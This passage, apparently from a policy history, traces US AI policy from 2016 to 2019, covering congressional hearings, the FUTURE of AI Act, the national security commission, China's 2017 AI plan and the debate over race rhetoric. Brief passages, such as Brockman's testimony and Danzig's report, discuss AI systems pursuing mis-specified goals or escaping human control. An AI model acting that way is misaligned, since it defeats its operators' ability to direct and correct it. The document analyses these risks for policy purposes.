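The Council's recommendations on cooperation were much more modest. In Recommendation 20, it asked the government to develop a strategy for international engagement on AI and a list of topics that needed "international engagement and monitoring". In Recommendation 21, it asked the government to deepen its contacts with foreign governments, international organisations, companies, universities and others, to exchange information and help them collaborate on AI research. On the ladder of responses, Recommendation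 21 counts as exchanging information. Neither recommendation mentions restraint, verification or rules for general AI.

The Council went a little further in the accompanying text, writing that countries would need to develop "international frameworks" to promote AI research and address any challenges. It did not define the term, which could have meant anything from shared principles to a treaty. It was clearer about technical standards, which it wanted to be voluntary and led by industry, an approach already established in American law and policy.

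The section on cooperation mostly presents AI as a source of useful products and economic growth. The Council wanted countries to explore its uses in health care, manufacturing and communications, and in dealing with problems such as natural disasters, climate change and wildlife trafficking. It expected the United States to help coordinate research worldwide through partnerships with other governments, and listed American leadership and competitiveness as aims of foreign policy on AI.

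The State Department contributed a short list of issues to watch: privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and the effect of AI on long-term employment. These were reasonable subjects for diplomats, since personal data, cars and jobs all cross borders, but governments could respond to these problems as they developed. The list did not include general AI, which some researchers feared might leave no chance to recover from a first serious mistake.

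American officials had already discussed AI directly with other governments, "including Japan, the Republic of Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom, and Italy". All six were American allies. China was not named, but the word "including" means the list may be incomplete, so the two countries may also have discussed AI. The Council also reported that AI had come up at the UN, the G7, the OECD and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). China belonged to the UN and APEC, so its diplomats may have taken part in some of those talks. Still, the list suggests that China was not the partner the Council most wanted to publicize, although an agreement to avoid a race would have depended more on rivals than on allies.

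The Council treated long-term risk and foreign policy separately. It introduced its chapter on global matters by saying that AI raised questions in international relations, cybersecurity and defence "in addition to the long-term challenges of AI". Of the 23 recommendations, Recommendation 11 came closest to connecting general AI with other countries. In it, the Council asked the government to watch what those countries were doing but did not propose talking to them about it.

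In the report, the Council justified federal spending on basic research by treating it as a public good that companies underfund. It did not extend this reasoning to countries, as the Global Priorities Project soon would, or use it to argue for sharing the cost of safety research with other governments.

Officials had not yet drawn up the list of topics for international engagement that Recommendation 20 called for, so they could still add general AI to it.

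## Congress and the Trump administration, 2016 to 2018

Donald Trump won the presidency on 8 November 2016, less than four weeks after the Council published its report. The recommendations had no legal force, so his administration could carry them out, change them or ignore them. Digitopoly's *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI* (2016), a blog post from that December, suggested that the actions resulting from the White House's work might matter more in the long run than the election, depending on how much one expected of AI. Those actions still depended on the election, because Trump would choose the people who took them.

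### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Congress took up the subject before Trump was inaugurated. On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) cited the Council's report and its 23 recommendations as background.

In his opening statement, published by his office in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Ted Cruz talked about earlier diagnosis of disease, smoother traffic and faster economic growth. He mentioned other countries only as competitors, saying that "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and might affect its security. He did not mention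 general AI.

According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), the senators asked about long-term risks and referred to Elon Musk, who had compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that there was a lot of hype about general AI and that people should look at what was possible. Andrew Moore, who had advised the White House on testing, compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could only search where people told them to.

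Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", whereas Holdren and Smith had considered it very unlikely within 20 years. Brockman still concluded, much as the Council had, that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer, because this would also help with later ones. The senators were questioning him about a warning from Musk, who was then co-chair of OpenAI.

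*Statement of Greg Brockman* advised the United States to "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research" with other countries. Companies already worked this way. DeepMind, for example, had published the basic techniques it used to master Atari video games, but not the details of how it applied such techniques to make Google's data centres more efficient.

This was a good argument for scientific exchange, but Brockman based it largely on American advantage. He wrote that openness had concentrated the world's AI research around the United States, and that the experts it attracted would help keep the economic benefits there. A country gains from sharing, so this kind of cooperation requires very little of it, while an agreement to avoid a race would require it to give something up.

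Brockman also supported the Council's recommendations on monitoring, and suggested that public contests would give officials an objective measure of progress. In 2004 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest for self-driving cars in which the best entrant completed seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a course through a simulated city. Results like these are much easier to interpret than experts' impressions, though each contest measures a narrow skill. Brockman acknowledged that more general systems would need new kinds of test.

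### A smaller science office

The officials who had run the inquiry left with Obama. OSTP's staff fell from about 135 under him to about 35 by the middle of 2017, and the office had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the technology investor Peter Thiel, became deputy chief technology officer in 2017 and led the office's work on AI.

Monitoring may have continued after the cuts, since the Council's AI subcommittee drew its members from departments across the government. But the White House had lost most of the people who understood why the Council wanted reports on milestones and might have pressed for them.

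In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, told an interviewer that AI taking over American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar. He was answering a question about employment, though the remark is sometimes quoted as a forecast of general AI. His view was still a sharp change from December 2016, when the Obama White House published a report on AI and the economy. If the Treasury secretary did not expect AI to affect jobs for at least 50 years, he was unlikely to see general AI as a reason for diplomacy.

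On 10 May 2018, the administration hosted companies and researchers at a White House summit on AI for American industry. Kratsios told the guests that the government would not try to solve problems that did not exist, and that it would not limit itself through international commitments based on fear of worst-case scenarios. *America's uneven approach to AI and its consequences* (Aaronson, 2020) misdates the summit to May 2019.

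He did not say which commitments he had in mind, and he may have meant ones on autonomous weapons or on regulation in general. Read literally, though, the policy ruled out a treaty like Wilson's, with its worst-case rule. The Obama White House had also put off rules for general AI but left open the question of international frameworks.

At the summit, the White House announced the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior officials from the agencies that fund research. Its remit included international policy matters that concerned several agencies, but its main job was to advise on federal research priorities and help agencies coordinate their research. Felten's subcommittee continued under it, and both belonged to the National Science and Technology Council. AI now had more senior attention inside the government than in 2016.

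Lynne Parker, who had co-led the task force that wrote the 2016 research plan, joined OSTP that summer as assistant director for AI, restoring some of the experience the office had lost. More of the plan also survived than of the Council's recommendations on diplomacy. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, shows that the plan's 2019 edition kept all seven original subjects, including safety and security, and added a strategy on partnerships with the private sector.

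### A bill that defined general AI

In December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act in the House and the Senate. John Delaney, a Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Republican, who co-chaired the AI Caucus, led the effort in the House. Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey sponsored the Senate version.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* defines artificial general intelligence as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". The Council's definition was similar but covered only cognitive tasks. A machine that could do any scientist's work but could not comfort a friend might therefore count as general AI under the Council's definition but not under the bill's.

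The bill would have required the secretary of commerce to set up a committee to advise on general and narrow AI. The committee would have had 19 voting members: five from universities and other research bodies, six from industry, six from civil society and two from labour organisations. It would have had 540 days from enactment to report to the secretary and Congress.

One of its ten subjects was "International cooperation and competitiveness", but the only example given, "the competitive international landscape for artificial intelligence-related industries", concerns competition. The compatibility of international regulations appears under another subject, which is mainly about who is legally responsible when an AI system breaks the law.

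The committee would also have had to carry out a long list of studies, on subjects including jobs, bias, privacy, ethical standards and whether technology was outpacing consumer protection law. None of the required studies was about keeping control of a very capable machine or working with other governments, although the committee could have added subjects of its own. Eight federal bodies would each have had a guaranteed non-voting seat, including the departments of education, labour and transportation but not the State or Defense Departments.

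Naming general AI in a bill still mattered, because officials would have had to receive outside advice on it, and critics could have complained if the committee ignored it. But the sponsors chose the Commerce Department, which handles trade and industry, and listed American competitiveness first among the committee's subjects. According to *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, the bill made the department responsible for leading the government's AI policy. The House text only requires the department to create the committee.

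Neither the Senate nor the House version of the bill passed. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) records that the Senate bill went to the commerce committee the day it was introduced and died there. The House bill had eight cosponsors, and six committees, including foreign affairs, shared responsibility for it. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) dates its last major action to 22 May 2018.

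### The House hearings of 2018

Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, led a House subcommittee on information technology that held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. That September they published a white paper, *Rise of the Machines*. It concentrated on four problems that all arise with narrow AI: lost jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Hurd and Kelly wanted the government to spend more on research and warned that the United States could lose its lead to China.

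The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology discussed general AI at a hearing on 26 June, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Barbara Comstock, the Republican who presided, opened by explaining the difference between narrow and general AI, and said that general AI was decades away. She quoted Musk's claim that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. She said this sounded far-fetched but that scientists were discussing it. She added that her constituents were more worried about "less existential issues", such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

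Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, agreed with Comstock about the timing. He thought general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all".

Brockman testified again, and he was now much less willing to treat general AI as a question for later. He said the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold, while the usual improvement in computer chips would have produced a 12-fold increase. OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years without any breakthrough in hardware, which would mean about 17 more doublings, or a further increase of more than 100,000-fold. Nobody knew whether this would be enough for general AI when combined with better algorithms, but Brockman said "we can't confidently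 rule it out".

Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat, asked why Brockman and the GAO disagreed. Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly sceptical, and that human intelligence was very hard to imitate, particularly when nobody had properly defined it. This is a fair reason to doubt that more computing power must produce general AI. Brockman's figures measured developers' inputs and could not show how much ability each doubling of computing power would add. But Brockman was claiming only that general AI might come sooner than expected. Persons's reasons for doubt did not rule that out, and they gave little support to any particular date, including one decades away.

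Brockman told Congress that general AI could go wrong in several ways: machines could end up "pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator", malicious people could take over systems, or the economy could grow for its own sake instead of improving people's lives. The first was Bostrom's central worry, and Brockman was raising it as someone trying to build the technology.

He mainly asked the government to measure progress, so that policy could rest on forecasts instead of intuition. He added that "Measurement is also a place where international coordination is actually valuable", and that this was important for spreading safety and ethical standards around the world. On the ladder of responses, this counts as exchanging information. It would have been cheap, and it was more definite than the Council's recommendations because it gave governments something to work on together, but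 he did not say which countries should take part or who should organise it.

Measurement would also have required agreement on what to look for. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* defined general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Randy Weber, a Republican from Texas, asked Brockman what work that meant. Brockman mentioned starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites, and conceded that the field did not entirely agree on a definition. A system could meet his definition without having the emotional and social abilities included in the FUTURE of AI Act's definition. Two governments using these different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same system was general AI.

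Brockman told Weber that he did not think "we have much ability to change the timeline to this technology", because so many organisations were involved. If he was right, governments could prepare for general AI but could do little to delay it. That view was consistent with a proposal about measurement, but it left much less reason for a treaty to slow development. Brockman did not discuss whether an agreement between governments might change the timeline.

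When Marc Veasey, a Democrat, asked how seriously to take the worst-case predictions, Persons warned against being driven by science fiction. He wanted people to consider the risks of each use of AI separately, because self-driving cars and financial services carry different risks. Walport and Craig had given the British government similar advice in 2014, and Persons's advice suits general AI no better than theirs did.

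### What the members said about other countries

When members mentioned other countries at the June hearing, they mostly talked about competition. Lamar Smith, the science committee's Republican chairman, quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that "the leader in AI will rule the world". He said that, by some accounts, China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, and that the European Union had a preliminary plan for $24 billion of public and private investment between 2018 and 2020. He complained that the Defense Department's unclassified investment had been only $600 million in 2016.

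Smith compared more than a decade of Chinese spending with a single year at one American department. Spread evenly, $7 billion through 2030 comes to less than $600 million a year. According to the White House report of October 2016, the US government as a whole had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Smith's comparison was therefore poor evidence that the United States was falling behind. These figures do not prove that the country was safely ahead, however, because Chinese companies and local governments may have spent far more than Smith's figure suggests.

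Weber said that big investments by China and Europe "already threaten U.S. dominance in this field". He ended his questioning by asking the witnesses, yes or no, whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in "a really bad spot" competitively. Brockman, Persons and the third witness, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, all said yes.

It would have been surprising if they had said no. Still, a country can want to lead in AI and also want an agreement that stops competitors from neglecting safety. In the race model, a leader with a large advantage can be careful without losing, so American dominance might even have reduced the danger. But this holds only if the leader uses its advantage for safety, and Weber asked about competitiveness.

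### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

On 13 August 2018 Trump signed the annual defence authorization act, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission had 15 members, most of them chosen by members of Congress. Horvitz and Moore, who had testified to Cruz's subcommittee in 2016, joined it.

The law's definition of AI closely resembles the general definition in the FUTURE of AI Act. It includes systems designed to think or act like a human, but the law does not define general AI separately or specifically instruct the commission to study it, though the commission's broad mandate allowed it to. The FUTURE of AI Act, which stalled, would have made general AI part of its committee's job.

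Congress asked the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. The subjects it had to review included American competitiveness, ways to maintain a technological advantage, and "developments and trends in international cooperation and competitiveness", such as foreign investment in AI. The FUTURE of AI Act contains almost the same phrase, followed by an example with almost the same emphasis.

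The commission had to examine the risks of military AI, both American and foreign, including "escalation dynamics", the ways in which a crisis might turn into a larger war. This part of the mandate gave more scope for cooperation between rivals, because no country can fully control the danger of escalation alone and two hostile states may both want to reduce it. But it concerned weapons, and Congress did not ask for anything similar on general AI.

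The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, from its final report of March 2021, argues that the United States could not "compete with and counter" authoritarian rivals alone. It calls for a coalition of like-minded countries that would coordinate their technical standards, research and export controls, and offer alternatives to digital infrastructure made in China.

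Such a coalition is a form of international coordination, and it might well have helped democracies agree on how to use AI responsibly. It would have done much less about a race, because it was meant to strengthen one side against the other. A separate agreement with China would still have been possible, though perhaps harder to negotiate if China saw the coalition as an attempt to hold it back.

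### The executive order of February 2019

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order launched the American AI Initiative and put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating it. Unlike the 2016 report, the order contained nothing about general AI.

The order required the United States to promote an international environment that supports American research and "opens markets for American AI industries", while protecting its advantage and keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It therefore treated other countries mostly as customers, research partners or threats.

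Aaronson, a trade expert at George Washington University, found a similar mixture in the administration's 2017 National Security Strategy. In it, the administration promised an economy that "collaborates with allies" and also prioritized AI as a way to keep a competitive advantage. The administration said it was ready to engage with other governments, but Aaronson argued that "engagement" did not always mean cooperation. She pointed to proposed export controls on AI and tighter visa limits, and said the administration had alienated close scientific partners such as Canada, France and Japan.

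Aaronson wanted American officials to think of AI as a global public good. She meant that AI could help every country with problems such as overfishing if researchers shared their work and had good data. Wulfsohn had applied the same idea to making superintelligence safe. Aaronson's argument supports more openness in research, but openness alone would not settle who should hold back in a race.

The 2016 report had already made competitiveness an aim of foreign policy on AI, but Trump's order was much more specific about markets and about protecting technology from rivals.

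Some of the administration's critics wanted it to compete harder. Two months before the order, New (2018) complained in *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that the country still lacked a comprehensive plan. He set out six goals for one. The goal most directly about foreign policy was free trade in data, so that other countries' rules would not hold back American companies.

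### What became of the 2016 recommendations

The Council's recommendations on monitoring and diplomacy had mixed results. Recommendation 10 was for regular reports to senior officials, especially on milestones. Such reports could have stayed confidential, so the public documents cannot establish how often officials received them. The government did publish an account of its work on AI from 2016 to 2019. Its key messages, as NITRD summarizes them, are that federal agencies were funding a wide range of research and that this research had benefited the country and produced important breakthroughs. Such an account can be useful to Congress, but it does not show how close the world is to general AI.

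Recommendation 11 was to monitor AI in other countries. Congress gave the National Security Commission part of this task by asking for a review of foreign investment. At the June 2018 hearing, Smith also compared countries by how much they spent. Spending is easier to measure than technical progress but is a weak substitute for it, because a country could spend a great deal without getting closer to general AI, or make an important discovery cheaply.

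In Recommendation 12, the Council had asked companies to keep the government informed. Brockman welcomed this in 2016 and offered to learn from officials what OpenAI should track in its own work. In June 2018 he told the House that he was encouraged by some work at the GAO and the Defense Department, but that the conversation between government and industry was "not happening to the extent that it should". He spoke for only one company, which wanted more attention paid to general AI, but he was the sort of person the Council had hoped to hear from.

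The government carried out part of Recommendation 21, on exchanging information and collaborating on research. By late 2020 it had joined G7 statements on AI, agreed to common principles through the OECD and made a declaration with Britain on research. Under the declaration, the two countries would recommend priorities for joint work and encourage researchers and students to collaborate. The White House called engagement with "likeminded partners" a key pillar of its strategy.

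Recommendation 20 of the Council's report was for a government-wide strategy on international engagement. The 2019 order set out some international aims, but more than four years after the report, the National Security Commission was still recommending an international strategy to coordinate policy on AI and other emerging technologies across the government. It wanted the State Department to lead this work. The commission found that the department had "no clear lead" for emerging technology, and that allied governments regularly said they were unsure which senior American official to contact about AI.

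## National security analysis, rivalry and China's position

In June 2018 some members of Congress expressed fear of losing US dominance in AI, a view that had spread quickly in Washington over the previous year. On 20 July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for AI with targets up to 2030. Six weeks later Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for Congress, introduces the subject with these two events.

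Rivalry made a safety agreement more valuable but also harder to reach, because each side could suspect the other of using the talks to catch up. Two American studies meant for national security officials considered what a country in this position should do. They dealt mainly with AI well short of general intelligence.

### Lessons from four earlier technologies

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the first study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, on behalf of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in July 2017. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, had co-led the task force behind the White House research plan in 2016. He had also published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

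Allen and Chan thought AI might eventually change national security as much as nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technologies had, so they examined how the US government had managed those four. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, says the goals they emphasised were preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and mitigating catastrophic risks.

The nuclear case showed that a radical technology can make governments consider radical policies. After 1945 the United States proposed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, including its own. The Soviet Union refused. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the offer as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An American proposal on AI could have met the same suspicion in China, particularly if it froze development while the United States was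 ahead.

Allen and Chan considered a general ban on military AI unrealistic and recommended managing the competition instead. They expected military AI to be as hard for states to resist as military aircraft had been. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, but this did not prevent air warfare in the First World War.

Biological weapons were a more hopeful precedent. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weaker states more than a country that already had nuclear weapons. A leading power can therefore want restraint for selfish reasons, without trusting its rivals. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme.

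Most of the 11 recommendations in Allen and Chan's study aimed to strengthen the United States. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017) reported the study's calls for war games about AI and more military investment. Only one recommendation directly concerned agreements with rivals. Under it, the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department would study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty. Allen and Chan also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to set up AI safety organisations, and DARPA to fund research on fail-safe systems.

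The recommendation on treaties was more definite than anything in the 2016 White House report, because it named the departments and the question they should study. But it recommended only study, and it was about uses of AI. Governments can ban a use, such as an autonomous weapon, without restricting the underlying technology, but a general system could be dangerous whatever its owner's purpose.

### Why Danzig thought superiority was not enough

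Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argued that superiority would not make the country secure.

Superiority protects a country mainly by deterring enemies, who choose not to attack if they expect to lose. Deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have one. New technology also spreads soon after its invention, often to countries that spend less on safety. American success would therefore put more complex systems into more hands and create more ways for those systems to interact. Danzig concluded that pursuing superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody could reliably estimate.

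This makes the formal race model less reassuring for a leader with a large advantage. The model includes only the winner's precautions, whereas Danzig described many countries using the technology at once, with an accident in any of them possibly harming the others. He gave escaped pathogens, computer viruses, radiation and AI systems as examples.

Military officials often answered such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision to use force. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), Danzig said they could not rely on this as much as they would like. A commander who sees the battle only through data a computer has selected cannot independently check the computer.

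Breaking Defense gave an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The computer of an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British jet for a threat, and the operators failed to override its decision to fire in time. Both of the jet's crew members died. The army then took its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died.

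Danzig compared the larger danger with the start of the First World War. Railways and mass mobilisation pressed governments to move before their enemies did. Germany's plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him it was impossible. Danzig feared that military AI could similarly leave leaders formally in charge of plans they did not understand and could not change, a danger that does not require general AI.

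His domestic recommendations included designing systems to fail less harmfully and planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks. He also printed a checklist that Matheny used before starting new programmes at IARPA. Its questions covered how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence agencies might misinterpret the programme. The checklist was easy to adopt because an agency can ask these questions without negotiating with anyone, but it could only restrain projects that IARPA itself was considering.

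Danzig went much further than Allen and Chan on cooperation. He wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems, through:

- agreed systems for reporting accidents
- shared controls
- common plans for emergencies
- norms
- treaties

He told Breaking Defense that this work should include China and Russia, and used nuclear arms control as his model. Arms control had been laborious and imperfect, but it had produced hotlines and inspections. In the 1960s many experts had expected dozens of nuclear powers, but in 2018 there were nine.

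Several of Danzig's proposals had nuclear precedents. In 1971, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Danzig acknowledged that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy themselves or change their own code and do not gather the information used to decide whether to fire them.

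Hatz describes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required the two sides to work closely together and trust each other, because explaining a safeguard could reveal secrets about the system it protected. This is a reason to begin by sharing accident reports, which need much less technical detail than shared controls.

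In another model in Hatz's review, investment in safety can even increase the risk by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner. Danzig's case for cooperation still holds despite these objections, because a country gains if its rival has fewer accidents, but the objections make "shared controls" the hardest item on his list.

When CNAS launched the report on 4 June 2018, officials from IARPA and DARPA, who might have acted on it, joined Danzig on the panel.

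### China's plan and the question of what it meant to lead

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, completed its AI plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan called for China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020, to have some world-leading technologies by 2025, and to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) puts it. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 and more than 1 trillion in 2030.

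American officials and analysts usually described the last target in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) as a plan to take the lead, but the Chinese wording is less clear. The word that DigiChina translates as "primary", 主要, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no equivalent of "a" or "the". DigiChina translates the same word as "major" earlier in the plan, in a phrase about developed countries. The target could therefore mean that China would be one major centre for AI among others.

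The rest of the document is clearly ambitious, with the State Council calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanting Chinese industry to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. DigiChina's translation and the second English version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), both state that China was to build a "first-mover advantage". Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, also spoke of making China a global leader in science and technology when he explained the plan to Xinhua in *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The translation matters because other countries could also succeed if China were among the leaders, but not if it were the single leader.

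In the plan, the State Council said that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China was behind them in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. American politicians then cited the plan as a reason for the United States to do more, so each government could sincerely present its own effort as a response to the other's.

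Some American accounts made the Chinese effort look more centralised than it was. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted that technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, and expected some of the government's goals to be difficult to reach. Duettmann and colleagues warned against treating China as one closed actor with a single aim. A negotiator who made that mistake might offer the government terms that Chinese companies or local officials had no interest in carrying out.

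### What the plan contains on safety and cooperation

The State Council recognised that AI might disrupt employment, privacy, law, social stability and international relations. It wanted officials to minimise the risks and keep development "safe, reliable, and controllable". China was to have the first version of a legal and ethical system for AI by 2025, and the ability to assess and control its 安全. This word covers both safety and security, so it can refer to a machine that malfunctions, an attack by hackers or a threat to the state. DigiChina translates it sometimes as "safe" and sometimes as "security". American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to discuss AI 安全 while having different topics in mind.

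Later in the plan, the State Council called for monitoring and early warning. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan did not call for milestone monitoring.

The State Council's plan mentions general AI, but this is easy to miss in the English translation. A list of research topics includes mathematical models for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for general AI, which DigiChina translates as "common AI". The plan also calls for research on systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Both passages are about making AI more capable. Unlike the American research plan of 2016, the Chinese plan has no paragraph on long-term safety.

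The plan's most important passage on international cooperation is in the part on laws and ethics. There the State Council said that China would take an active part in the global governance of AI, study major problems that countries had in common, and cooperate more closely on laws and international rules. It named two common problems, the safety supervision of AI and 机器人异化, which DigiChina translates literally as "robot alienation". The State Council did not explain the second phrase, which might refer to robots becoming something their makers did not intend, or to what robots do to people. If it means the first, it is the closest the plan comes to a concern about losing control of advanced AI.

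The wording of China's plan was at least as open to coordination as the 2016 White House report, but the passage was only one sentence in a long development plan and specified no partner, forum or date. The plan also called for civilian and military researchers to share their results with each other, so a foreign government might reasonably worry that anything it contributed to a joint civilian project would reach the Chinese armed forces.

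### Chinese leaders' statements in 2018

Xi Jinping himself repeated the offer the next year, in a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. He wrote that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and governance that countries needed to explore together. He said China was willing to work with other countries to develop AI, protect security and share the results. Liu He, a vice premier who was also China's chief trade negotiator with the United States, told the conference that countries should respect each other and cope together with a technology that could do both good and harm.

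Six weeks later, on 31 October, Xi spoke about AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. He called AI an important way to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He also told officials to study and prevent potential risks, and used the plan's phrase about keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable.

The difference between the two statements does not prove that the offer to foreigners was insincere. American officials also promised to collaborate with other countries while seeking to stay ahead of them, and Xi mentioned risk to both audiences. Still, the Politburo speech is better evidence of his priorities, because he had less reason to reassure that audience. Neither statement contained a proposal that another government could accept or reject. China was more specific about autonomous weapons, on which it took a position in United Nations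 talks.

The introduction to a briefing for senior Chinese officials, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, listed countries that already had national AI strategies, starting with the United States.

### Putin's remark

Putin made his remark on 1 September 2017, in a televised lesson for Russian schoolchildren on the first day of the school year. The wording varies between translations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) has "whoever becomes the leader in this field will rule the world", while a June report from CNAS (2018) has "the ruler of the world". The meaning is the same, but most people who quoted the remark left out the surrounding comments.

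Putin was warning against domination by one country as well as describing what a leader would gain. Just before that remark, he told the children that AI brought enormous opportunities and also threats that were hard to predict. Straight afterwards, he said that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly on it, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share the technology with the whole world, as it shared nuclear technology.

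The promise to share was weak evidence of Russian policy. Russia was not close to leading in AI, so it gave up nothing by making the promise, and its sharing of nuclear technology had consisted largely of selling power stations. The remark, made to schoolchildren, was equally weak evidence of a Russian plan to dominate the field. Lamar Smith nevertheless quoted it in Congress as a reason for American investment. Elon Musk, reacting a few days after the speech, wrote that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

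### The dispute over race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that describing AI development as a race was itself dangerous. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, presented at a conference on AI and ethics in early 2018, distinguishes three risks.

Describing AI as a race is risky even if nobody is racing, because people who believe a rival is about to win have less patience for public discussion, shared standards and careful regulation, all of which take time. A second risk is that competitors in an actual race may neglect safety or come into conflict. A third is that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for might give the winner too much power over everyone else.

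The first risk is the original part of the argument. The Cold War shows how it can work. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. The United States was in fact well ahead, but belief in a "missile gap" helped build support for making more missiles.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested alternatives to describing AI development as a race, for example calling it a shared project for the good of humanity or a way to solve problems such as disease. They wanted researchers, who had some influence on governments and the public, to avoid encouraging the idea of a race.

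The rivalry existed whether or not people called it a race. In January 2018 the US National Defense Strategy identified AI as one of the key technologies for the armed forces. China's State Council wrote about international competition in a document addressed to its own officials, and it did not get the idea from American journalists. Companies were also competing for a small number of expert researchers. Governments would still have had to decide how to respond to this competition if they had stopped using the word "race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

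The reply is correct, but it doesn't refute their point. Rivalry can be more or less hostile, and in the race model more hostility means less caution. If rhetoric increases hostility, it can make an existing competition more dangerous. Nobody had measured the size of this effect. Alarm about a race may also have made some people keener on coordination, as it apparently did with Musk.

There were better objections to the word "race" itself. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, although competition over military AI could be one. A race also implies that someone can win, but in February 2018 another article from CNAS (2018) judged that neither the United States nor perhaps any other country was likely to gain an uncontested edge, since companies were driving much of the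 progress and ideas and researchers crossed borders easily. A government that believed this would gain less from hurrying and have more reason to prepare to live with capable rivals.

Participants in the 2018 Foresight workshop suggested investigating whether states could be persuaded to compete over the security, predictability and control of their AI systems. This would make use of the rivalry between them, but only if governments could see who was ahead, and safety is harder to demonstrate than skill at a game such as Go.

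### Whether Washington and Beijing had a channel

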